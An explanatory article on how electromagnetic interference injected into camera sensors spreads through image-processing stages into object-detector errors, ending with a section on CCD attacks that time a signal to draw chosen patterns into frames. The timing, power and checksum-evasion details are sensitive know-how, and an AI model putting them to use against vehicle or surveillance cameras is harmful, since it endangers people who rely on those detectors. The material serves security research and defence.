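# How image processing in cameras carries electrically injected sensor errors into object detectors

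## How a colour camera turns light into input for an object detector

An object detector is a program that takes a picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, drones and surveillance systems use detectors, mostly on pictures from colour cameras. *ILLRAW* (2026) describes a modern camera as a lens, an image sensor and an image signal processor (ISP), the hardware or software that turns the sensor's output into a finished colour image. The sensor produces a raw mosaic, a grid with one colour reading (red, green or blue) per pixel, and the ISP estimates the two missing colours at each pixel.

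Those readings begin as tiny electrical signals, which outside interference can alter. In electromagnetic injection, someone deliberately radiates a signal that the camera's wires or circuits pick up. This signal adds to the camera's own, so the ISP builds its image from partly false readings. The effect on the detector depends on where the false signal enters and on each processing step after that point.

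### From light to numbers

Every pixel contains a photodiode, which builds up electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it during the exposure. A photodiode measures only brightness, so manufacturers cover the sensor with a Bayer filter, a repeating 2×2 pattern of one red, two green and one blue filter. Each pixel therefore measures one colour, and half of them measure green, to which daylight vision is most sensitive. Many sensors also have optically black pixels, whose photodiodes are covered to block all light. Their output gives the zero level, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, also use it to detect injection.

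Exposure time and gain (the amplification of the signal) determine how bright the raw mosaic is, but its values are noisy at any setting. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP-Driven Data Modeling* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2025) models this noise as the sum of shot noise, from the random arrival of photons, and read noise, from the electronics. The variance is λr + λs·y, where y is the brightness, so the noise grows with the light but never falls to zero in the dark. Noise filters in cameras are designed to smooth out this random scatter, whereas an injected signal can have a regular pattern.

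How the charge leaves the pixel depends on the sensor's design. A CCD (charge-coupled device) exposes all its pixels at once, then moves the charge across the chip to a shared output. A CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) sensor, which is cheaper and now much more common, reads its pixels row by row. Many CMOS cameras also expose the rows one after another, which is called rolling shutter. In the version that Zhang and colleagues model, the circuit reads out each row while the next one gathers light. The timing of a disturbance therefore determines which rows of the picture it affects. If a sensor reads 1,000 rows in 30 milliseconds, a disturbance during 3 of those milliseconds affects the readout of only about 100 neighbouring rows, so the error tends to appear as a horizontal band.

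An analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) measures each voltage and assigns it a whole number. A 12-bit converter has 4,096 levels, and a 14-bit converter has 16,384. After this conversion, a stray voltage does no harm unless it is large enough to turn a 0 into a 1.

The numbers travel to the processor along a cable or circuit-board traces, commonly under CSI-2, the MIPI Alliance's camera standard. CSI-2 groups the numbers into packets. A long packet typically carries one row of the picture, according to the chip maker Texas Instruments (2026), so a damaged packet usually means one damaged row. Thanigasalam (2025), in slides on the standard, describes error correction for the packet's header and a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) for the long packet. The CRC is a short checksum that the sender computes from the data and the receiver computes again. In the layout that Texas Instruments (2021) documents,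 the header's code can correct one wrong bit and detect two, while a 16-bit CRC covers the pixel data. The CRC can detect damage but not repair it. Some systems respond by discarding the row, which is called row loss and can leave a colour strip, a horizontal band of wrong colours.

### From the raw mosaic to a picture

*Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists ten stages of a conventional ISP in approximate order, starting with black-level subtraction. Heat frees some charge even in optically black pixels, so they rarely read exactly zero, and the ISP subtracts their level from the other readings. The subtraction has to be right for each colour separately. In an example from *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026), a very dark raw image took on a strong colour cast when the software multiplied it by 200, and subtracting a separate correction from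 each of the four filter positions removed the cast. The ISP then finds dead or stuck pixels and fills them in from their neighbours.

Demosaicing then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels. At a green pixel, a simple method averages the two adjacent red readings to get the red value and the two adjacent blue readings to get the blue value. Two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are therefore estimates, and one wrong reading causes errors in several pixels around it. Plain averaging also mixes colours from both sides of a sharp edge, so better algorithms try to average along the edge rather than across it. *FreqAdapt* (Li and Li, 2026) points out that demosaicing can introduce false colours and blur fine patterns even when the sensor data is sound.

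The numbers in a raw mosaic have no colour labels, so the ISP assigns red, green or blue to each one based only on its row and column. If the data shifts by one row, the ISP treats red and blue readings as green, and green readings as red or blue.

The camera then reduces noise and applies white balance, which multiplies the colour channels by different gains so that grey objects look grey under the scene's lighting. *BurstGP* (2026) models white balance as one gain per channel followed by clipping, which limits values to the range from 0 to 1. A 3×3 matrix then converts the sensor's colours into standard ones by mixing the three channels, so an error that was only in red spreads to green and blue. For the tone curve, *BurstGP* raises each value to the power 1/2.2, which brightens dark areas considerably (0.01 becomes about 0.12), and then applies a further tone adjustment. Sharpening boosts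 edges, and if it is too strong, it also boosts noise. The result normally has 8 bits per colour, or 256 levels instead of several thousand.

The order of these steps is not fixed. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) puts white balance and noise reduction before demosaicing. The order probably matters for a corrupted reading, because a filter that works on the raw mosaic can remove a single outlier before demosaicing spreads it into a small coloured blotch.

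The last steps before the detector are compression and resizing. JPEG compression permanently discards some detail and often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Detectors commonly take images of a fixed size; *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* resized the training images for one of its detectors to 640×640 pixels. When software shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring pixels, a single wrong pixel fades, but a band of wrong pixels dozens of rows high survives. Most of this processing is designed for human viewers. According to *RAW-Adapter* (2025), many ISP operations put image quality ahead of usefulness for machine vision.

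### How interference gets in

A wire or a copper trace picks up some energy from passing radio waves whether or not its designer meant it to. The energy appears as an extra voltage on top of the intended one. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of over 80 papers on deliberate interference, write the sum as

V(t) = V_true(t) + T(V_adv(t))

V_true is the voltage the circuit should carry, V_adv is the signal from the attacker's antenna, and T describes how much of that signal arrives and in what form. T depends on frequency, distance, angle and the device's casing. Power cables, analogue traces and digital data lines can all act as unintended antennas.

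The signal's frequency matters because a conductor takes up far more energy at its resonant frequencies than at others. Shorter traces resonate at higher frequencies, but the direction of the field and the circuits at either end of the trace also matter, according to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*. The sensitive frequencies are hard to predict, so researchers mostly find them by trial. More power induces a larger voltage, which makes the false signal more likely to dominate the true one, but too much power damages the circuit. Greater distance reduces the induced voltage. The antenna in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests stood between 5 and 20 centimetres from the target, and Jiang and colleagues found that most published attacks need physical access or close proximity. Stronger equipment may extend the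 range, but they regard that as largely unverified.

The waves that couple well often oscillate much faster than the signals a sensor circuit handles, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen explain how they can still alter the sensor's reading. The sampling circuit in front of an ADC weakens fast signals by the factor 1/√(1 + (ωRC)²), where ω is the angular frequency and R and C are the circuit's resistance and capacitance. Its cut-off often lies well above the ADC's sampling rate, so some signals faster than that rate still get through. Amplifiers are also never perfectly linear. Suppose the output contains a small term a·v², proportional to the square of the input v. An input of A·sin(ωt) then produces a constant offset of a·A²/2 as well as oscillations, because a squared sine is never negative. If the attacker varies A slowly, the offset varies with it, and the ADC records that variation as part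 of the measurement. This derivation covers sensors in general and does not establish which circuit inside a given camera is responsible.

Corruption can enter a camera as light, as charge or voltage, or as data. The earliest is light, which a laser, an infrared lamp or a flickering source adds to the scene before the Bayer filter. Such attacks need a line of sight, and in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021), Köhler, Baker and Martinovic call them coarse and often suspicious. Their own method acts after the photodiode has turned light into charge and before digitisation. It changed the brightness of a CCD image down to individual pixels. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues produced coloured bands in a CMOS camera's images without any packet loss. They inferred that their signal, too,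 had acted on the pixels directly, though they did not measure the voltages there.

After digitisation, a receiver circuit on the link compares each voltage with a threshold to read it as a 0 or a 1, so an injected voltage has to push the signal across that threshold to change a bit. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on cameras at this stage. According to Jiang and colleagues' survey, the two electrical routes can have similar effects on the picture. They pose different problems for the attacker, though, because a CMOS sensor may have thousands of ADCs to influence at once, whereas the link carries all the pixel values on a few fast data lines.

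The checksum, or CRC, can detect only errors that arise after the transmitter computes it. In Efinix's *Functional Description* of a CSI-2 transmitter for programmable chips, the block that generates the CRC sits inside the transmitter, which receives pixel data that is already digital. The company's receiver, described in a matching *Functional Description*, checks the CRC before it converts the bytes back into pixels. Suppose a stray voltage ahead of the ADC changes a pixel's value from 500 to 620. The transmitter computes the checksum from 620, so the false reading passes the receiver's check. If interference on the cable changes the value instead, the checksum has already been computed from 500 and almost certainly won't match. Encrypting the link would not prevent errors ahead of the ADC from passing because, as Giechaskiel and Rasmussen stress, there is no way to authenticate the analogue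 measurement itself.

### Detectors, their errors and their scores

Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose a modest number of regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and refine its box. One-stage detectors such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once") skip the proposals. YOLO divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes, classes and confidence scores for every cell in a single pass, which is faster and was for a long time somewhat less accurate (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). Both designs tend to find the same object several times, so they typically finish with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. Transformer detectors such as DETR don't need that step. A transformer is a neural network that can relate every part of its input to every other part, and DETR uses one to fill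 a fixed number of slots, each with one object or "no object".

Users of a detector normally ignore boxes whose confidence score falls below a chosen cut-off. Birchfield ran Faster R-CNN on a photograph of two cats and two remote controls. With a cut-off of 0.7, it reported exactly those four objects. It also produced boxes for a couch and a bed, each covering most of the picture, with scores of around 0.54. Interference can therefore change what a detector reports without erasing a car from the image, by lowering the car's score below the cut-off or raising a doubtful box's score above it.

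*GlitchHiker* divides the resulting mistakes into three types, which Zhang and colleagues adopt and most of this research can use. In a hiding error, the detector misses a real object. In a creating error, it reports an object that is absent. In an altering error, it gives a real object the wrong class, such as "truck" for a bus.

To count such errors, researchers label the real objects, usually by hand, and compare the detector's boxes with the labels. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the fit: the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. Two boxes of 100×100 pixels, one of them shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a labelled object reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Two ratios follow:

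- Precision = correct detections / (correct + false detections)
- Recall = correct detections / (correct detections + missed objects)

In an invented street scene with ten labelled objects, an altering error counts as two mistakes, because the detector misses the bus and reports a truck that isn't there.

| Frame | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
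| One hiding, one creating and one altering error added | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Three correct boxes and both false ones vanish | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the last row, precision is perfect even though the detector misses half the objects, so precision alone is a poor measure of harm.

Both ratios also change with the confidence cut-off. Average precision avoids this by ranking the boxes from most to least confident and summarising precision over all levels of recall. Suppose a picture contains three cars, and the detector's boxes are, in order of confidence, right, wrong and right, with the third car missed. Precision is 1 when the first car is found and 2/3 when the second is found, and the missed car contributes 0, so the average precision is about 0.56. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all object classes. It combines hiding, creating and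 altering errors into one number, so a drop in mAP does not by itself show which of them occurred.

Researchers often report two versions of mAP. mAP@0.5 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while mAP@0.5:0.95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted box, with an IoU of 0.67, is correct under the first version but passes at only four of the ten thresholds under the second. The second score can therefore fall when the detector still finds every object but places the boxes less exactly.

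## How an error in raw sensor values spreads through image processing

Simple arithmetic is enough to work out the size and colour of an injected error in the processed picture, by adding a known amount to a clean raw mosaic and applying the ISP stages in turn. Measuring the error's effect on a detector takes experiments, including those that replace individual stages. The worked examples below use invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 255 unless stated otherwise. They follow the pixel layout in *Frequency-Domain Methods for Demosaicking of Bayer-Sampled Color Images* (Dubois, 2005), in which the top row runs green, red, green, red, the next row runs blue, green, blue, green, and the pair repeats.

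### From one wrong reading to a coloured blotch

Bilinear demosaicing, the plain averaging of neighbours, treats the three colours separately. Alleysson, Süsstrunk and Hérault (2005), in *Linear Demosaicing inspired by the Human Visual System*, write it as two 3×3 tables of weights, one for red and blue and one for green. Suppose every pixel in a grey patch should read 100, but one red site reads 140. The finished picture then has these errors in its red channel:

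| | | |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | +20 | +10 |
| +20 | +40 | +20 |
| +10 | +20 | +10 |

The wrong reading has a weight of 1 in the red value at its own site, 1/2 at the four nearest neighbours and 1/4 at the four diagonal ones. Each nearest neighbour is a green site between two red ones, and each diagonal neighbour is a blue site with red sites at its four corners. The green and blue channels are still correct, so the patch has a reddish blotch. An error at a blue site spreads in the same way.

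Green sites are twice as common as red ones, so a wrong green reading spreads less. An error of +40 stays +40 at its own site and adds +10 at each of the four nearest neighbours, where it has weight 1/4. Summed over all pixels, the red error grows to four times its original size and the green error to twice.

A very small sensor error is hard to notice because demosaicing adds errors of its own. In *A Review of an Old Dilemma*, Jin, Facciolo and Morel (2020) added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to test mosaics and demosaiced them with seven algorithms. The root-mean-square error of the results was between 3.2 and 5.1, and nearly all of it came from the demosaicing.

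### How a colourless error becomes coloured

Suppose interference adds 10 to every reading in a single green-and-red row of the grey patch. The error is the same at every site in the row, so it has no colour of its own. After bilinear demosaicing, red is too high by 10 along the whole row. Green is too high by 10 at the green sites but only by 5 at the red ones, where two of the four neighbours lie in unaffected rows. Blue is correct because every blue reading comes from the rows above and below. This produces an orange-yellow line with a fainter reddish line on either side. The same error in a blue-and-green row produces a blue-green line.

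If every row in a tall band has the same offset of 10, demosaicing raises all three channels by 10 inside the band and adds colour only at the edges. White balance then colours the interior. With gains of 2, 1 and 1.6 for red, green and blue, the offset becomes (20, 10, 16).

With those gains, white balance turns a grey surface's raw readings of (50, 100, 62.5) into (100, 100, 100). If interference adds 10 to each raw reading, the result is (120, 110, 116), a slightly pink grey. If it subtracts 10, the result is (80, 90, 84), which is greenish. The tint appears because the error is added to the signal. Multiplying every raw reading by 1.1 would give (110, 110, 110), which is still a neutral grey.

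Real gains can be more unequal than these. *Demosaicking of Noisy Bayer-Sampled Color Images with Least-Squares Luma-Chroma Demultiplexing* (Jeon and Dubois, 2012) gives red : green : blue gain ratios of 1.86 : 0.69 : 1.0 for the Canon 10D and 1.72 : 0.68 : 1.0 for the Nikon D70. On the Canon, a raw offset that becomes 10 in green would become about 27 in red and 14 in blue.

The matrix that converts the sensor's colours into standard ones usually strengthens the tint, because it subtracts part of each channel from the others. For example, a matrix with the rows (1.6, −0.5, −0.1), (−0.3, 1.5, −0.2) and (0, −0.6, 1.6) leaves greys unchanged but turns the error (20, 10, 16) into (25.4, 5.8, 19.6), almost doubling the gap between red and green. Lee and Hirakawa (2020), in *Lossless White Balance For Improved Lossless CFA Image and Video Compression*, warn that colour correction, white balance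 and gamma correction can amplify the errors that compression introduces into raw data. These stages apply the same arithmetic to an electrical error.

### Why interference that alternates between rows comes out as colour

Alleysson and colleagues showed that a raw mosaic is the sum of a full-resolution brightness image and colour signals that switch sign from pixel to pixel. Dubois gave a simpler derivation. If x counts the columns and y the rows, both from 0, the reading at each site is

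f(x, y) = L + C1·(−1)^(x+y) + C2·[(−1)^x − (−1)^y]

with

- L = (R + 2G + B)/4, the brightness
- C1 = (−R + 2G − B)/4, the balance between green and magenta
- C2 = (B − R)/4, the balance between blue and red

The formula gives L + C1 = G at the top left corner (x = y = 0) and L − C1 − 2C2 = R one pixel to the right. On a grey surface the channels are equal, so C1 and C2 are zero and the mosaic is smooth. A coloured surface makes neighbouring pixels alternate regularly, and demosaicing has to turn that alternation back into colour. The method in *Color Filter Arrays for Quanta Image Sensors* (2019) multiplies the mosaic by the same alternating pattern, which makes the colour signal constant, and then smooths away everything that still varies quickly.

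An electrical error that alternates between rows goes through the same procedure. Suppose it adds 10 to the even rows and subtracts 10 from the odd ones, giving 10·(−1)^y. Multiplying by (−1)^y gives a constant 10, which the decoder cannot distinguish from a real difference between red and blue. All the red sites lie on even rows, so every red reading is too high, and all the blue sites lie on odd rows, so every blue reading is too low. Half the green readings are too high and half too low. The picture therefore gets a fairly even reddish tint instead of fine stripes.

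Bilinear demosaicing gives these errors over a large area, before white balance:

| Error in the raw mosaic | Red | Green (average) | Blue | Tint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 everywhere | +10 | +10 | +10 | None yet |
| +10 on even rows, −10 on odd rows | +10 | 0 | −10 | Reddish |
| +10 on even columns, −10 on odd columns | −10 | 0 | +10 | Bluish |
| +10 and −10 in a chequerboard, with + at the green sites | −10 | +10 | −10 | Green |

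Reversing the signs gives the opposite tints. The signs in the formula also depend on which pixel is at (0, 0). Lee and Hirakawa start at a red site, so their version looks different but describes the same mosaic.

Fast interference can also alternate in this way. In a sensor that samples a whole row at once, the error in each row depends on the injected signal's value at that moment. A signal that completes 3.5 or 100.5 cycles between one row and the next has the opposite sign at each row. An exact match is unlikely, and a slight mismatch makes the colour drift. At 100.45 cycles per row, the tint is reddish for about ten rows, bluish for the next ten, and so on. This is one possible cause of the rainbow bands that Zhang, Wang and colleagues recorded.

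Fine detail in the scene can cause the same confusion without any interference. Dubois gives the example of a standard test photograph of a lighthouse, in which a picket fence often comes out with rainbow patterns. He compares the problem to analogue colour television, which also sent brightness and colour in one signal. Television engineers could filter the two before combining them, but a camera's sensor records them already mixed. The University of Ottawa's *Frequency Domain Analysis and Associated Demosaicking Algorithms for the Bayer Structure* also describes the reverse confusion, in which rapid changes of colour produce false brightness patterns that often look like a zipper.

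Dubois's remedy relies on C2 occurring twice in the formula, once alternating by column and once by row. Fine detail usually disturbs only one copy in any small region, so his algorithm measures the local energy near each and gives more weight to the copy with less. On 24 standard photographs, it had the lowest average error of the four methods he compared. Row interference disturbs only the copy that alternates by row, so the algorithm could in principle turn false colour back into faint grey stripes.

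However, the algorithm is less suited to an error that alternates exactly from row to row. It measures energy at 0.375 cycles per pixel, a pattern that repeats about every 2.7 rows, while the real colour signal is at 0.5 cycles per pixel, or every two rows. Given the width of Dubois's filters, an error at exactly 0.5 cycles per pixel produces only about a twentieth of the peak response, which ordinary texture in the scene can easily outweigh. Dubois designed and tested the method for scene detail, and whether it helps against electrical errors is unknown.

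The order of white balance and demosaicing also matters here. Lee and Hirakawa note that unequal channels push brightness detail into the colour signals. The grey surface with raw readings of (50, 100, 62.5) has a C1 of about 22 and a C2 of about 3. Applying the white-balance gains before demosaicing brings both to zero, which makes the scene easier to decode. By contrast, an equal electrical offset has no colour signal until the gains give it a C1 of −4 and a C2 of −1. With bilinear demosaicing the final error is the same in either order, but an algorithm that compares the channels may give different results.

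### Black level and clipping

Black-level subtraction comes near the start of the ISP and can completely remove an offset that also reaches the sensor's masked (optically black) pixels. *High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (2025) notes that sensors with masked pixels around the edge allow software to measure and subtract the offset of each row. If interference adds 10 to every pixel in a row, including the masked ones, the subtraction removes all of it, but it removes none of the interference that reaches only the light-sensitive pixels.

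A correction that doesn't account for shifts in individual rows leaves bands in the image. *In-flight calibration of ESA Hera's HyperScout-H imager* (2026) examined a spacecraft camera that was not under attack. After the standard correction, row averages still had a standard deviation of about 2.1 units, compared with 0.25 for column averages. The sensor converts all the pixels in a row at once against a shared reference voltage, so a fluctuation in that voltage shifts the whole row.

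The subtraction can also introduce an error. Suppose interference raises the optically black pixels by 10 but doesn't affect the others. An ISP that uses the black pixels to set the zero level for the whole frame then subtracts 10 too much from every pixel, and the grey surface becomes greenish, at (80, 90, 84).

The zero level is hard to get right even in normal use. According to *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, it depends on the gain setting, exposure time and sensor temperature, so the value stored with a raw file is often slightly wrong. In strongly amplified dark scenes, this typically gives the shadows a purplish tone. Unequal colour gains would produce such a tone from a small positive offset. For example, if a black pixel on a 12-bit sensor is one unit too high out of 4,095, multiplying its value by 100, applying red, green and blue gains of 2, 1 and 1.6, and raising the result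 to the power 1/2.2 gives an 8-bit colour of about (65, 47, 58), a dim purple.

Clipping removes errors that push a pixel value outside the allowed range, and no later stage can recover what was removed. In a black area, rows with an error of +10 keep it, while rows with an error of −10 are clipped to zero. The errors averaged zero before clipping but average +5 afterwards, so later smoothing leaves a haze instead of cancelling them. In a white area, clipping removes the positive errors and leaves the negative ones.

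Programmers who simulate interference need to avoid overflow when they add an error to a pixel value. An 8-bit number cannot exceed 255, and Birchfield shows that the widely used Python library NumPy returns 44 for 220 + 80 instead of stopping at 255. This mistake would turn bright pixels dark, a much larger error than the programmer meant to add.

### Edge-aware demosaicing

Many demosaicing algorithms compare the differences between neighbouring readings horizontally and vertically, then average in the direction where the differences are smaller. When a single row is too high by 10, as in the example, the vertical differences are large and the horizontal ones are zero. The algorithm therefore averages along the row, as it would for a thin horizontal line in the scene, and green becomes too high by 10 at every pixel of the row. If it then reconstructs red and blue from their differences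 to green, as many algorithms do, blue also rises by 10. The result is a grey line, one row high and at full strength, instead of the orange-yellow line that the bilinear method produces. The grey line has a sharper false edge and shows no false colour until white balance tints it.

The comparison fails when the error alternates between rows, such as +10 in one row and −10 in the next. Readings of the same colour in the same column lie two rows apart, so a reading that is too high by 10 is compared with others that are also too high by 10. There is no difference in either direction, and the false colour stays. The only remaining clue is that green readings in adjacent rows differ by 20, which a flat coloured surface would not cause.

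More complex algorithms have not removed the ambiguity. *Frequency Enhancement for Image Demosaicking* (2025) reports that existing methods still produce false patterns, such as coloured moiré, in fine textures. It attributes some of these errors to incomplete separation of the three colours.

### Why noise reduction can leave bands in place

Averaging reduces random noise because the errors of different pixels partly cancel. If each pixel has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 pixels has an error with a standard deviation of 1. But if all 100 pixels in a row share an offset of 10, averaging along the row leaves the offset at 10. If only one row has the offset, averaging over five rows reduces the error to 2 but spreads it to all five. In the middle of a band 50 rows high, all five rows have the same offset, so averaging them does not reduce it.

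Many denoisers explicitly assume that errors in different pixels are independent. Jin and colleagues write that all classic denoising algorithms were designed for white noise, which has no pattern from pixel to pixel. *RPG-VST* (2026) describes modern image restoration as relying increasingly on denoisers trained on white noise of constant strength, which raw data doesn't have. A mathematical transform can make the strength of raw noise roughly constant so that these denoisers still work, but it doesn't make a regular stripe random. Some classic denoisers also average similar patches from different parts of the image. A band may supply many similar patches with the same offset, and averaging those patches reproduces the band.

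Demosaicing makes even random noise correlated between neighbouring pixels. Jin and colleagues applied three demosaicing algorithms to white noise with a variance of 400. The variance rose to between 715 and 972 in the brightness signal and fell to as little as 43 in the colour signals. But the remaining colour noise varied slowly across the image, which takes stronger filtering to remove. The denoiser worked best when they set it for about 1.5 times the noise in the raw data. With one neural demosaicing algorithm, this setting raised a standard quality score from 27.3 to 29.4 decibels.

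Jin and colleagues concluded that demosaicing should come before noise reduction. A follow-up, *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024), found that some filtering before demosaicing is unimportant at low noise levels but necessary at high ones. Both studies used random noise, so their conclusions may not apply to bands.

When the error alternates between rows, a filter that works before demosaicing can leave it untouched. Several raw denoisers split the mosaic into four half-size images: one red, one blue and two green. The +10 rows then supply the red image and one green image, and the −10 rows supply the blue image and the other green one. The error is constant within each image, so there is no stripe to remove. *GALOSH* (2026) instead converts each 2×2 block into one brightness value and three colour values. The alternating error cancels in the brightness and appears as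 a constant in one of the colour planes.

Training a denoiser on more realistic errors helps somewhat. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* compared networks trained on increasingly detailed noise models. Adding rounding errors and a random offset for each row improved the results, but a colour cast remained. Adding a random offset for the whole image removed much of the cast. The best results came from a separate network that estimated this whole-image offset and subtracted it before the denoiser ran. The paper's noise model gives each row an independent offset, so a band of 50 rows with a common offset would still be unlike the denoiser's training data.

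### Sharpening and the tone curve

Sharpening increases the error in thin stripes and at the edges of wide ones. A common method subtracts a blurred copy from the image and adds the difference back. If a stripe one row high has an error of +10 and the blur averages three rows, the blurred error is 3.3, the difference is 6.7, and the sharpened error is 16.7. The rows on either side fall by 3.3, which gives the stripe dark borders. In a wide stripe with the same initial error, the error in the edge rows rises to 13.3 while the interior stays at 10.

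The tone curve enlarges errors in dark areas and shrinks them in bright ones. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the curve raises each value to the power 1/2.2, an error that changes a dark pixel from 0.01 to 0.02 shifts it by about 12 levels in the finished 8-bit picture. The same error of 0.01 at a brightness of 0.5 shifts the pixel by less than 2 levels.

Shot noise grows with brightness, and Jeon and Dubois calculated that a curve of this kind makes it almost equally strong at every brightness. In their simulation, the signal-to-noise figure varied from 30.7 to 43.1 decibels across ten brightness ranges before the curve was applied, and from 33.9 to 36.8 after it. An injected offset doesn't grow with brightness, so the curve makes it stronger in dark areas than in bright ones. A band across a street scene at night could be obvious on the dark road and almost invisible where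 it crosses a lit shop window.

### Automatic exposure and white balance

Most stages keep an error at or near the pixels where it started, but automatic settings can spread it to the rest of the picture. One simple form of automatic white balance sets the gains so that the average of the frame is grey. Suppose the whole frame shows the grey surface from before, with raw readings of (50, 100, 62.5), and a band with an offset of 10 covers the lower half. The averages become (55, 105, 67.5), so the algorithm lowers the red gain from 2 to about 1.91 and the blue gain from 1.6 to about 1.56. The lower half is now (115, 110, 113), which is less pink than it would be with the original gains. The upper half is now (95, 100, 97), which is slightly green. The correction has roughly halved the tint in the lower half, but it has given the upper half an opposite tint about as strong as the one that remains.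 The difference in colour between the halves is almost as large as before.

Automatic exposure responds to brightness in a similar way. If bright bands raise the average, the camera may shorten the exposure of the next frame. A shorter exposure reduces the light collected from the scene but not a voltage that enters after the photodiode. If the scene's signal falls from 100 to 80 and the injected error stays at 10, the error grows from 10% to 12.5% of the signal. Reducing the gain at a point after the interference enters would shrink both by the same proportion. In a dark scene the camera raises the gain, which amplifies any error already in the signal. Because these settings usually rely on earlier frames, the picture may stay too dark or tinted for a short time after the interference stops.

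### Compression and resizing

JPEG compression divides the picture into 8×8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from a uniform value to rapid alternations. It rounds the rapid patterns most coarsely, so faint stripes that alternate from row to row may vanish. An alternating error in the raw mosaic often survives compression because demosaicing has already converted it into a uniform tint, which JPEG preserves well.

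Many JPEG files store colour at reduced resolution, often one value for each 2×2 group of pixels, which weakens small blotches. For the error of +40 at a single red site, the group containing that site has errors of +40, +20, +20 and +10, which average +22.5. A coloured band many rows high keeps its full strength except at its edges.

Resizing by averaging also preserves wide bands, but halving the picture's height this way cancels stripes that alternate between +10 and −10 in brightness from one row to the next. Some fast resizing methods skip pixels instead of averaging them. If the software keeps only every second row, it keeps either all the +10 rows or all the −10 rows, so the stripes become a uniform change in brightness.

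## Electromagnetic changes to single pixels in CCD cameras

The worked examples so far mostly added the same error to whole rows or bands. In a CCD camera, interference can change chosen pixels, and researchers have used this to draw letters, flames and a car into the picture.

### One output for every pixel

The charges in a CCD pass through a shared output one at a time. In the common interline design, each photodiode passes its charge to a vertical register, a column of storage cells. The vertical registers move the charges one row at a time into a horizontal register, which feeds them one by one to the output. An amplifier and an ADC then process the pixels in order, from the first in the top row to the last in the bottom row.

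Köhler and colleagues give three reasons why the CCD design is susceptible to injection. The charge travels a long way, so interference can enter at many points. The amplifier comes late on that path, so it also amplifies any interference picked up earlier. Because the pixels are read one at a time, a brief disturbance can change one reading without affecting the next.

CCD cameras contain a circuit that removes some noise. *GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the circuit samples each pixel's output twice, once at the reset level and once with the pixel's charge present, and amplifies the difference. A slow disturbance should cancel because it is almost the same in both samples, but a 50 MHz signal can differ greatly between them because it reverses sign every 10 nanoseconds.

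### How timing sets the position

A hypothetical CCD that reads 400 rows of 1,000 pixels 50 times a second reads 20 million pixels a second, or one every 50 nanoseconds. A well-timed pulse of 50 nanoseconds changes a single pixel. Delaying the pulse by 50 nanoseconds moves the error one pixel to the right, and delaying it by 50 microseconds moves the error down one row. To draw a pattern, an attacker changes the signal's strength every 50 nanoseconds, in the order the camera reads its pixels.

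The attacker's rate has to match the camera's. If it is too fast by one part in a thousand, each row of the pattern starts one pixel further left than the row above, so the pattern leans. The pattern also drifts from frame to frame, which changes its colours because the same part of the signal falls on a red pixel in one frame and a green one in the next.

An attacker who matches the rate still doesn't know when a frame begins. Köhler and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the camera's pictures and so can't find out. Their patterns therefore appeared at random positions and could start near the bottom of one frame and continue at the top of the next. Ren and colleagues could choose the position because they picked up the weak radio signals that the camera gives off, which reveal when each frame and row starts.

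### Readable text in the dark and unreadable barcodes

Köhler and colleagues tested a professional camera used in industrial automation and a simple CCTV camera. They placed each camera in a dark, shielded box about 3 centimetres from an antenna transmitting at about 100 milliwatts. They assumed that an attacker knows the camera model, has experimented on another unit and can get close to the target.

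They measured the disturbance with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for two identical images. At the most effective frequency, the SSIM between normal and disturbed frames fell below 0.4 for both cameras. Even at ineffective frequencies it stayed below 0.8, because the cameras' automatic settings amplified ordinary noise in the dark. The team saw no effect with the cameras switched off, which suggests the signal entered the cameras rather than the cables or the recording equipment. They concluded that 100 milliwatts was too weak to work from more than 50 centimetres away.

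To show how much detail the method could carry, the team transmitted an image of a conference banner to the professional camera at its highest gain. People could make out the text and a city skyline in the resulting frame, and Google's image-recognition service recognised the text correctly. The claim of single-pixel precision is based on each step of the signal lasting as long as the readout of one pixel. But the team could not target a particular pixel because they did not know when a frame began, and one step could spread over two neighbouring pixels.

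The barcode test used more ordinary lighting. The team put a lamp and a cardboard box with two barcodes in front of the professional camera, which was still 3 centimetres from the antenna. They chose exposures and gains suited to an indoor space with ceiling lights and transmitted random noise, which needs no synchronisation. For each setting, a standard barcode program searched 500 normal frames and 500 disturbed ones. The program succeeded on only half of the normal frames at the darkest setting but on more than 99% at brighter ones. With interference, the rate fell to 1% in the worst case, although the noise was barely visible.

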